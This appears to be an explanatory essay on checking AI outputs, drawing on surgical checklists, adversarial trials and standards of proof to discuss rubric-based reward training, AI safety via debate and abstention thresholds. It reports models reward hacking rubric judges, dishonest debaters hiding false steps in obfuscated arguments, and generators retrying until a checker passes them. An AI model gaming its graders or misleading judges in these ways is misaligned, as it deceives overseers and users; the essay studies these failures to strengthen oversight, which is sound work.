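A model trained on such a score may learn to raise it without giving better answers, a problem known as reward hacking. This happened early with the checklist method, when models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a maximum-weight item to every checklist for whether the response addressed the request directly and without padding.

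To measure how much of a model's progress was real, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical and science questions, with another model judging each criterion. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, the same judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy once a model has trained against it, because training favours whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

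A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did much better. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of its new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer never stated, or accepted answers that addressed the right topic without making the right claim. A second judge may therefore miss much of what the first one missed, which often happens with panels of models.

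Even an accurate judge cannot mark an answer down for a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger judge, evaluators who had the rubric preferred the trained model, but evaluators without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found a similar pattern within the rubric. As the total score rose, scores for some aspects of quality fell, because training favoured the aspects that more criteria covered.

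*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger loss in medical consultations. Training raised the answers' coverage of expected content by five percentage points, but their appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. Two judges from different model families then compared pairs of answers without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all. These judges are also models, so their preferences do not settle which answers were better. But a judge related to the one used in training found a smaller loss, so evaluating with a related judge may understate the damage.

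These results seem to contradict the gains from checklist training in 2025. This may be partly because the earlier method chose between answers the model had already produced, which gave the model less opportunity to learn to produce answers the judge would wrongly accept. Several of the benchmarks used to test that method also counted how many stated requirements an answer met, which is close to what the checklists rewarded.

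Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model cannot adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weak rubrics before training. Xia and colleagues compare answers with each other on each aspect of quality separately, so that an aspect with many criteria does not outweigh the others.

People can also game a checklist without training a model. In 2024, NeurIPS tested a language model as an assistant for its author checklist, and Baumann and colleagues describe it as helpful but gameable. AI referees could similarly be gamed by having a model rewrite the papers.

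### A summary that passes every item

Suppose the manager of a hospital in a rich country asks a model for a short summary, with citations, of whether making the surgical checklist compulsory would reduce deaths. The model answers that it would. It reports that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in a study of 7,688 patients at eight hospitals, and that the odds of death at a Dutch hospital were 77% lower when staff completed the whole checklist. It notes that neither study was randomised, but concludes, citing the first study again, that the manager can expect deaths to fall by nearly half.

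| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary answer the question directly? | 10 | Yes |
| Does every figure have a citation? | 25 | Yes |
| Does each cited study contain the figure? | 30 | Yes |
| Does the summary give death rates, not only relative changes? | 15 | Yes |
| Does it mention a limitation of the evidence? | 20 | Yes |

The summary scores 100%, and every verdict is correct, but the advice is still wrong. The summary leaves out Ontario, where 101 hospitals in a rich country did roughly what the manager is considering and deaths hardly changed. It also presents the Dutch figure as an effect of the checklist, although the patients whose teams completed it may have been at lower risk to begin with.

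Someone who knew about Ontario could add a criterion, "Does the summary report large studies that found no benefit?", with a weight of 25. The summary would then score 100 out of 125, or 80%. A second summary that discusses Ontario correctly, but gives only relative changes and mentions no limitation, would score 90 out of 125, or 72%. Training on these scores would favour the first summary, which misleads the manager.

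A broader criterion, such as "Is the conclusion justified by all the relevant evidence?", would cover both mistakes. But to answer it, the judge would have to search the literature and weigh the studies, which is the task the rubric was supposed to break into easier parts.

### What a rubric leaves out

Like clinical checklists, grading rubrics list specific items chosen in advance, but they usually leave out the rule that one "no" stops the work. A surgical team that has confirmed the allergies, antibiotics and equipment still may not operate on the wrong patient. When a rubric's items are combined in a weighted average, an answer with a fatal fault can still score well by meeting enough minor requirements. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* defines an acceptable answer as one that meets every requirement, but it trains on a weighted average of the scores for each requirement.

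Grading with a model judge also leaves out the conversation that the checklist prompts. The open questions at each pause let a nurse raise a problem that nobody put on the list, but a model judge that answers only the listed questions cannot report that the manager's summary ignores Ontario.

The most important difference between a surgical checklist and a training rubric is their purpose. The surgical checklist can be short because the team is already trying to do the whole operation well and needs reminding only of a few things people forget. When a rubric supplies the reward in training, the listed items become the whole goal. Hospitals can also start to treat the listed items as the goal when a government publishes their compliance rates. In Ontario, reported compliance approached 100%, but patients did about as well as before.

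Of the four conditions of transfer, open evidence holds best, because a person can check each verdict against the text. The condition that the judge's errors differ from the generator's is less likely to hold, especially if one model writes the answer, the rubric and the verdicts. The judge may have no stake in the result, but a generator trained on its verdicts has many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Negative findings have consequences only if developers design the system to act on them.

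Developers could require every output to meet a few criteria. If the judge finds that a medical summary cites a study that doesn't exist, the system would withhold the summary however well it scored on everything else. An agent could also check a short list before a step it cannot undo, such as deleting files or sending a payment, and stop if any item fails. Developers could also have a person, or a second model that has not seen the list, look for other possible problems.

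## Two opposed sides before a neutral judge

The hospital manager's summary left out the Ontario study. Someone whose job was to argue against compulsory checklists would have looked for evidence like that. Common-law courts rely on this motive by leaving each side, rather than the judge, to find what the other would prefer to leave out. AI researchers have proposed a similar method for questions that people can't answer alone, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge.

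### How a trial gathers evidence

In the adversarial system, the parties investigate. Each side looks for documents and witnesses, decides which to use, and usually goes over the testimony with its own witnesses before the trial. At trial, each side's lawyer questions its own witnesses, and the opposing lawyer then cross-examines them. Cross-examination can show that testimony is unreliable, for example because the witness stood too far away to recognise a face. It can also draw out facts that help the cross-examiner's side.

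The judge mostly listens. An appeal court may reverse the judgment if the judge intervenes too much, as Damaska pointed out in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975). A judge who knows nothing about the case before it starts would also struggle to ask useful questions.

Each side must disclose some of its evidence in advance, but American criminal cases require less than one might expect. Findley (2012) lists the main duties in *Adversarial Inquisitions*. Prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the defendant, and the defence must often give notice of an alibi. Both sides usually have to disclose their witnesses' earlier statements, though often only when the witness testifies. They can keep much of the rest secret until trial, so an opponent may have very little time to find the flaws in a document.

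In the inquisitorial system, which prevails in continental Europe, the court itself gathers and examines most of the evidence. In Damaska's account, the judge starts with a file that summarises what each potential witness knows. Witnesses belong to the court rather than to either side, and a lawyer who coached one could come close to committing a crime. The witness tells the story with little interruption, the judge asks most of the questions, and the lawyers add a few at the end.

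The file lets the judge ask good questions, but it also gives them an early theory of the case, and people listen more readily to answers that fit their theory. A passive judge can keep an open mind for longer. But they hear only what at least one side wants to bring up, and neither side will ask about a fact that embarrasses both.

### Why pay two advocates

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when self-interested parties will tell a decision-maker what they know, if they can hide information but cannot forge it. Suppose a buyer knows that the seller of a house has an inspection report. A shrewd buyer assumes that a report the seller won't show must be bad, so any seller with a decent report will show it, even without a rival. A naive buyer learns only what somebody chooses to reveal, and so benefits from a rival whose interests are opposed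 to the seller's and who will want to reveal whatever the seller hides. But rivalry alone is not enough, because rivals may want to hide the same fact, as two people selling houses on the same flood plain would.

That analysis assumes the parties already have the information. In 1999, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked how to get people to look for it. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains their argument with a decision-maker who can keep the status quo or change it in one of two opposite directions, A or B. Evidence may exist for A, for B, for both or for neither. If evidence for both turns up, it cancels out and the status quo stands. Because a contract that pays for effort or evidence couldn't be enforced, the decision-maker has to base pay on the final decision.

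A single investigator is hard to motivate under those rules. If the money comes with a change, an investigator who has found evidence for A will stop, since evidence for B would restore the status quo and forfeit the payment. If the money comes with the status quo, the investigator can earn it by doing nothing. It works better to hire one advocate for A and another for B. Let x be the chance that an advocate's search succeeds, and K the cost of searching. The advocate for A wins if that search succeeds and the other one fails, which has probability x(1 − x). A prize that just covers the cost of searching is therefore

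K / (x(1 − x))

When x is one half, the prize is four times K. Neither advocate has an interest in a fair outcome, but the decision-maker gets the results of both searches.

Beniers and colleagues add that the order of the searches matters. If the advocate for A finds evidence early, the advocate for B can no longer win outright and will give up unless restoring the status quo is also rewarded. Letting B's advocate start after A's has finished solves this, because the decision-maker can set the second prize based on what the first search found. However, this makes the decision slower or leaves less time for each search.

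Other models differ on which system is better overall. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000) finds that neither dominates. In their model, the parties know more than the inquisitor, but the inquisitor is neutral. An adversarial court compares the single most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an inquisitor averages a sample.

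An experiment from 2000 suggests that theorists can reach different answers because the better procedure depends on how much the opposing party already knows. Block and colleagues gave a damaging secret to the party who deserved to lose. The inquisitorial procedure uncovered more and led to more accurate decisions when the other party had no idea what the secret was, but the adversarial procedure did better when that party had a clue.

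### Law students as judges and lawyers

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind ran the most influential experiments on the adversarial system in the early 1970s. In the first, which Damaska describes in detail, panels of students decided whether a man had acted in lawful self-defence in a tavern brawl. They heard fifty short statements of fact, half of them favourable to the defendant. In the adversarial version, one person read out the favourable statements and another read the damaging ones, while in the other version one person read all fifty. The researchers had led half of the students to expect guilt, and those students convicted more often when they heard a single presenter. The format made no reliable difference to the other students.

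Damaska objected that the experiment did not test the presentation of evidence. Nobody questioned a witness, and the students apparently took every statement as true, so the exercise was closer to hearing closing arguments. The case also had no known right answer, so students who resisted the expectation of guilt may have been wrong to do so. The experiment supports the narrower claim that hearing opposed presentations weakens a prior expectation.

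The next experiment was about the lawyers. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students buy facts about the same kind of brawl and then choose which to pass on to the judge. Each fact cost more than the last. Half the students represented a client and expected to earn more if the client won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

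The partisans searched harder than the neutral students only when the evidence was against their client. When only a quarter of the facts favoured the client, partisans bought about 26 facts on average and neutral students about 20. Otherwise there was no reliable difference. Pairs of partisans didn't give the judge more distinct facts than neutral pairs did, but they changed the balance of the evidence, which the researchers found by comparing what each pair had discovered with what it presented.

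| Pair of lawyers | Balance of facts found | Balance presented to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Two partisan | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisan | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |

In the mixed pairs, the first number is the share of facts that favoured the partisan's client. Lind and colleagues saw some value in the shift from 25–75 to 36–64, because the first facts found may favour one side by chance, and extra effort by the weaker side corrects for this. But if three quarters of the evidence does point one way, the shift makes the case look closer to the judge than it is. The mixed pairs are more worrying, because a partisan who faced a neutral opponent gained an advantage whatever the evidence was like. Somebody who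 asks one model to defend a plan and another to give a balanced opinion has set up the same unequal contest.

### Unequal sides and convincing falsehoods

Real opponents are seldom as evenly matched as the law students. Findley cites a 1987 study of New York, which found that court-appointed defence lawyers investigated only 27% of homicide cases, 12% of other felonies and fewer than 8% of misdemeanours. The prosecution has the police and usually the crime laboratory. Demougin and Deffains make inequality central to their comparison in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*. They calculate that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state can control the amount of investigation, which in an adversarial system depends mainly on what each party can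 afford.

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that nobody could forge information, but witnesses can be wrong or lie. Findley reviews research in which witnesses, including dishonest ones, became more convincing as they rehearsed. In one experiment, warning prosecution witnesses to expect a hostile cross-examination made them more confident, especially when they were mistaken. So the prospect of cross-examination can strengthen the false testimony it is supposed to expose. Damaska adds that a skilled cross-examiner can make a reliable witness look doubtful.

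Taking a side also changes what lawyers believe. According to *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), playing an adversarial role skews people's reading of the evidence towards their own side. In *Alternatives to Traditional Adversary Methods of Presenting Scientific Expertise*, Gertner and Sanders (2018) note that people often consider adversarial proceedings fairer than inquisitorial ones but less accurate, particularly when experts testify.

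These objections apply more to how the parties gather evidence than to how they argue in court. Findley would therefore keep the courtroom argument but change the investigation. Lawyers in a public office would alternate between prosecuting and defending. The two assigned to a case would direct one investigation together, then argue over its findings.

### AI debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a training method that resembles an adversarial trial. Two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which model gave more true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and training makes each model better at winning. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

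The judge does not need to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow it down to the point they disagree on. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 173. The true figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is false, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After ten divisions, they are arguing about one number. If Alice says 1,001 is prime, the judge finds that it is 7 × 143, and Bob wins. The judge has done ten additions and checked one number. For a range up to about a billion, the debate would need only thirty divisions.

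Practical disputes can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one model submits a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function gives a wrong result. The coder traces through the function, the reviewer disputes one step that calls a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can check which version it runs in a minute, without reading the code.

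Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. A judge working alone can answer questions that take a reasonable amount of computation. A judge who sees a proposed solution can also handle problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. With a debate of reasonable length between perfect players, the same judge can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation took. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

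*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if a debate can decide a problem, the debate can be set up so that the number of items the judge must examine grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Going from an input with a thousand parts to one with a million would roughly double that number.

These theorems are about ideal debaters, who have unlimited computing power and so always find the false half. The judge also never makes a mistake, although the whole case may depend on the last small question. A debater who knows which small questions people tend to get wrong could steer the argument towards one.

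### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* tested the idea with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Dishonest debaters were evasive, so the researchers introduced a fixed structure of claims and objections. Dishonest debaters also made ambiguous statements and chose a meaning later, once they knew which one would help. To address this, Barnes and Christiano devised a form of cross-examination that no court could use. The system saves a copy of a model when the model makes a statement, and the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't adapt its answer.

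They did not find a remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and so that some step is false, but neither knows which. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test shows is not prime. A dishonest debater can pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to find the factors, which is far harder than showing that they exist.

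Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool anyone in practice. But they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they studied, and they describe how. A debater defending a wrong answer asserts a supporting claim that sounds natural and has about an even chance of being true, then repeats the process. The chance that five such claims are all true is about 3%, so the argument almost certainly contains a falsehood, but neither debater can say where it is.

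To the judge, a long argument with a hidden false step looks much like an honest one. In both cases, one side says that every step is probably fine and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks fifty at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. Two of them had reached about thirty steps each with less than half of the argument laid out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. Like the party in Block's experiment who had no clue to the secret, the opponent doesn't know where the mistake is, but here the side making the argument doesn't know either.

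### Prover-estimator debate

One solution is to make debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a person could check, as an earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and other researchers did in 2024. But a coding model would then have to document how and why every part of its program works, which gives up the main attraction of debate.

Prover-estimator debate instead changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to identify a flaw. Alice must then pick one of his numbers and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has written a tangled program with a bug that neither of them can locate, Bob can give low probabilities to her claims that the parts work. Alice can't reliably show that any of those probabilities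 is unreasonable, so Bob wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims make little difference to the conclusion. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps is not stable, because lowering each step's chance of being right from 99.9% to 99% lowers the whole proof's chance from 90% to 37%, if the steps are independent. An argument is more stable if it rests on several independent pieces of evidence and losing any one of them would weaken it only slightly.

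Some true claims may have no stable argument that Alice can find, and she will then lose while telling the truth. Because the burden of proof is on her, the protocol rejects more true claims in order to accept fewer false ones. That seems right for code that controls a power station. It is less attractive in mathematics, where long proofs often depend on every step, though a proof checker can handle many of those cases.

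The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors. The corrected theorem can't establish whether developers can train models this way or how often important questions have stable arguments, and both questions remain open.

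### When the debaters know more than the judge

Debate should help most when the debaters have information the judge lacks. In Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment, two programs had access to a whole image of a handwritten digit, and each tried to influence a simple image classifier's answer by revealing single pixels. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels revealed, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them. Milgrom and Roberts analysed this situation, in which opposed parties can hide information but not forge it.

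The next experiments used text. Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023, and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story to support their answers. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, had weaker models judge stronger ones and included tasks with no hidden text. Debate improved on the judge's own answers when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say these three studies show "some positive signs". The models tested are far behind those of late 2026, but the difference between the two kinds of task still matters to anyone designing a debate.

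Models can also have an advantage over the judge because they reason better from the same facts, as two Go masters do when an amateur watches. *Debating Truth* (2025) offers some support for debate where the material is public. In its system, two models argue for and against a factual claim, citing evidence, and a third gives the verdict. The system did significantly better than single models and other groups of models on AVeriTeC, a standard fact-checking test. The paper attributes this to fewer misread claims, less overlooked evidence and less speculation. But the researchers also trained the third model on artificial debates, so part of the gain may come from a better judge.

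A skilled argument can also mislead. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested this with detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each made three speeches, to reconstruct the scene, argue its case and rebut the other side. Both had the full story and were told not to invent facts. The researchers then changed how one side argued to see whether the verdict moved towards it, and concluded that cognitive biases compromise debate as a safety method. If the models followed their instructions, true facts arranged persuasively were enough to sway the verdict. An opponent can expose a false quotation but may have no good way to rebut misleading emphasis.

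Some systems copy court procedure closely. *L-MAD* (2026) has two models, acting as lawyers, argue before a model judge over whether a conclusion follows from given facts under the Japanese Civil Code. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) stages a criminal trial in five phases, with models as judge, prosecutor, defence attorney, defendant and stenographer. The judge may question the defendant, as an inquisitorial judge would. Such a simulation may be useful for studying procedure or preparing an argument, but it can't gather evidence as a trial does. The model playing the defendant has no memory of the alleged events, so its answers either come from the case file or are made up.

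### Debating or voting

Researchers also use the term "multi-agent debate" for a procedure with no opposed sides and no judge. *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes the usual version, in which several models answer a question independently, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A majority vote often settles the final answer. The study tested whether the discussion helps by comparing the result with a simple vote on the first answers. According to the summary in *Hear Both Sides* (2026), the vote alone can match the full debate.

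This is not surprising if the models have the same information and much the same training. If three out of five give the same wrong answer, a vote gets the question wrong. In a discussion, one of the other two might explain the mistake, but they might equally give in to the majority. *Hear Both Sides* tries to improve discussion by giving each model the previous round's majority answer, so that it can check that answer against the evidence and concentrate on disagreements. This may help a small model keep track, but it could also add to the pressure to conform.

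Given this result, a developer who has several models discuss a question should compare the discussion with a plain vote, which takes less compute, to see whether the extra rounds improve the answers. The result does not count against the kind of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which two models have to defend different answers and a judge can check the disputed point.

### Choosing opponents for a debate

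Two copies of one model are evenly matched, unlike a well-funded prosecutor and an overworked defence lawyer. But they share blind spots, so the judge will never hear a challenge to a false theorem that both accept. Models from different companies may catch more errors, but if one is much stronger, it may win with the worse case. The first condition of transfer, that checkers make different mistakes, therefore partly conflicts with the need for equal opponents. Two models of similar strength with different training are probably the best available compromise.

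The judge should have no stake in the outcome, which is easier to arrange with a person than with a model that may rate arguments higher when they resemble its own. Debaters can still learn to exploit a neutral judge's errors, because training rewards them for whatever persuades that judge, much as training on a rubric rewards whatever the grader wrongly accepts. The best protection is evidence that the judge can check. If a debater quotes a source, an ordinary program can confirm that the words appear there, and the judge can read the surrounding passage.

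During training, losing a debate automatically changes the model. After training, Irving and colleagues would let the model answer without an opponent or a judge. Nothing would then stop a wrong answer unless the developer ran a debate on that question too and withheld the answer if the model lost.

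## Who must prove what, and how strongly

In a prover-estimator debate, the model that makes a claim loses if it cannot find a stable argument for it, even when the claim is true. Courts need a similar rule because a judge must decide the case even when the evidence is weak. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short, and the standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) warn that an AI system that decides a case on weak evidence without applying these rules would bypass a basic part of fair procedure.

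### Two burdens and four standards

Lawyers divide the burden of proof in two. A party with the burden of production must bring enough evidence for the court to consider a point. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the judge or jury by the end of the case, and loses the point if they remain undecided. The two burdens can fall on different parties. A defendant who claims self-defence usually has to point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

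Four American standards matter most here, from weakest to strongest:

- Evidence sufficient to support a finding means that a reasonable person could believe the claim, whether or not the judge does. This is normally enough to show that a photograph is genuine, so that a jury may see it.
- A preponderance of the evidence means that the claim is more likely true than not. Most civil cases use this standard.
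- Clear and convincing evidence makes the claim highly probable. Courts require it before they end a parent's rights over a child, for example.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the standard for a criminal conviction.

Software that checks AI output also needs a rule for undecided cases, such as when a model judge times out or cannot open the source that an answer cites. Releasing the answer anyway puts the burden of proof on whoever might object to it, while withholding it puts the burden on the generator. A programmer can make this choice without noticing, because it may depend on what one function returns after an error.

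### Setting the threshold

The right standard depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an output is right, C_FA the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the output costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, and rejecting it costs p × C_FR. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, the preponderance standard. That suits an ordinary dispute over money, where wrongly making the defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly denying the claimant payment. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Courts have generally refused to put a number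 on reasonable doubt.

The same output can be acceptable for one use but not for another. If a wrong medication summary does 200 times as much harm as making a pharmacist rewrite a correct one, a hospital should accept a summary only when it is more than 99.5% likely to be right. A student revising for an exam could reasonably accept the same summary at a much lower probability.

The formula assumes that correct decisions cause no loss and that the only choices are to accept or reject. In practice, people can often spend time or money on another check before deciding. Another check is most useful near the threshold, where a little more evidence could change the decision.

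### When few outputs are right

The threshold applies to the probability that an output is right once it has passed the check, which can be much lower than the checker's accuracy. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 100 are right. A checker passes 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, so it passes 90 right outputs and 45 wrong ones. It judges 94.5% of the outputs correctly, but only 67% of those it passes are right.

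To reach Blackstone's 0.91, the checker would have to cut its false-pass rate from 5% to 1%, letting through only 9 wrong outputs along with the 90 right ones. Passing more of the right outputs would hardly help, because even if the checker passed all 100, only 69% of the accepted outputs would be right.

Before the check, the odds that an output is right are 1 to 9. A right output is 18 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (90% against 5%), so a pass raises the odds to 18 to 9, or a 67% chance. If half the outputs had been right to begin with, a pass would have raised the odds to 18 to 1, or a 95% chance. A developer who tests a checker on equal numbers of right and wrong answers may therefore expect 95% of the outputs that pass to be right, but find that only 67% are when the same checker is used on harder problems.

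A second check with the same error rates would raise the 67% to 97% if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If the two checks tended to miss the same errors, so that the second passed half of the 45 wrong outputs, the figure would rise only to 78%.

### Twenty attempts at a five per cent test

Any checker, including Aletheia's verifier, is easier to get past when the generator can keep trying. If a generator submits 20 wrong outputs and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Keeping the total risk near 5% would require a false-pass rate of about 0.25% per attempt.

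Twenty attempts by one model are rarely independent. If they all contain the same mistake, a checker that catches it once may catch it every time, so the risk is lower than 64%. If the generator adjusts its attempts based on what the checker has rejected, the risk may be higher.

The law limits retries directly. After an acquittal, the prosecution generally cannot try the same person again for the same crime, and a claimant who loses a civil case cannot usually bring the same claim again. Without such rules, a prosecutor with a weak case could keep retrying it before new juries until one convicted.

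Scientists face the same problem when they test many hypotheses. By convention, researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A researcher who tests 20 false hypotheses this way has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result, and readers of the published paper may never learn about the other tests.

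Science has two main defences against false positives, preregistration and multiple-testing corrections. In preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. A multiple-testing correction raises the standard of evidence for each test as the number of tests increases. The correction works only if researchers count all their tests, and preregistration lets others check the count.

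Preregistration seems to greatly reduce how often medical trials report a benefit. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American heart-disease trials in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to declare that outcome in advance, only two found such a benefit. Other things also changed over those decades, including the quality of existing treatment, so preregistration may not explain the whole drop.

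*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study of whether language models follow a stated standard of proof, used both defences. Moon fixed the main hypotheses before grading the models' answers and corrected for six tests with Holm's procedure. The strongest result had to meet a limit of 0.05/6, or 0.83%, the next a limit of 0.05/5, and so on. Moon concedes that the record is self-attested and that only part of it has an outside timestamp.

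A developer can apply the same two defences to an agent by setting the number of attempts in advance and reporting all of them along with the one that passed. Otherwise, a user who receives a program that passed its tests cannot tell whether it was the agent's first attempt or its twentieth.

### The gatecrasher paradox

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen challenged the idea that proof only requires a high enough probability. He imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organiser picks a spectator at random and sues for the price of a ticket, with no other evidence. The chance that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%, so the organiser has apparently met the civil standard of proof. By the same reasoning, the organiser could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

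Most people think the organiser should lose, and many still hesitate when the share of gatecrashers rises to 99%. If they are right, proof requires evidence about the individual case, not just a high probability.

Philosophers disagree about what makes evidence individual. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that it must be causally connected to what the person did. A truthful witness reports seeing the spectator climb the fence because the spectator climbed it, but the headcount has no such connection to any particular person. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher asked in 2012 what the evidence would have been if the spectator had paid. The witness would probably not have accused the spectator, but the headcount would have been much the same. They add that people have little reason to obey the law if courts rely on crowd evidence, since buying a ticket would barely change a spectator's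 chance of losing in court.

One reply is that if the organiser could have produced ticket stubs or a gatekeeper's testimony and did not, that failure is itself evidence. The organiser may have something to hide, which could bring the probability that the claim is true below one half. This reply explains the rodeo case well, but it does not help when no better evidence could exist.

A more direct reply is that courts should accept the statistics. Eyewitnesses often make mistakes, and a court that trusts a witness who is right 70% of the time over a statistic that is right 99% of the time will reach more wrong verdicts. Courts also rely on DNA matches, whose weight comes from statistics, although DNA passes the test that Enoch and colleagues propose, because an innocent person's sample would very probably not have matched.

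A confidence score can raise the same problem. If a model gets 95% of legal questions right, that figure describes its answers as a group, and it would be the same if this answer were one of the wrong 5%. Looking up the case that the answer cites gives evidence about the answer itself, since the search would probably have failed if the model had invented the case. A model's own estimate that a given answer is right falls somewhere between the two. It varies from answer to answer, but it may stay high when the model has learned something false about the subject.

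Accepting a model's outputs because of its track record seems reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, as when a program sorts email. It is much harder to defend when the output decides whether a particular person gets a loan or a diagnosis. That person can dispute a claim about their income or symptoms, but has no way to answer the claim that the model is usually right. The track record may also come from a different kind of question than the one in that person's case.

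### Paying models to abstain

A model can meet a higher standard of proof by declining to answer when it is unsure, but many still guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) reports that when three popular models were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year.

Kalai and colleagues blame part of the problem on grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. As Moon explains, they propose telling the model a threshold t and giving it t points for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so answering scores higher than abstaining only when p is greater than t.

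This is the cost formula in another form. At a threshold of t, a right answer gains 1 − t compared with abstaining, and a wrong one loses t. A wrong answer therefore loses three times what a right one gains at a threshold of 0.75, and ten times as much at 10/11, which matches Blackstone's ratio.

Announcing a threshold does not ensure that a model will follow it. Kalai and colleagues tried their rule on four frontier models, which abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a program that never answered.

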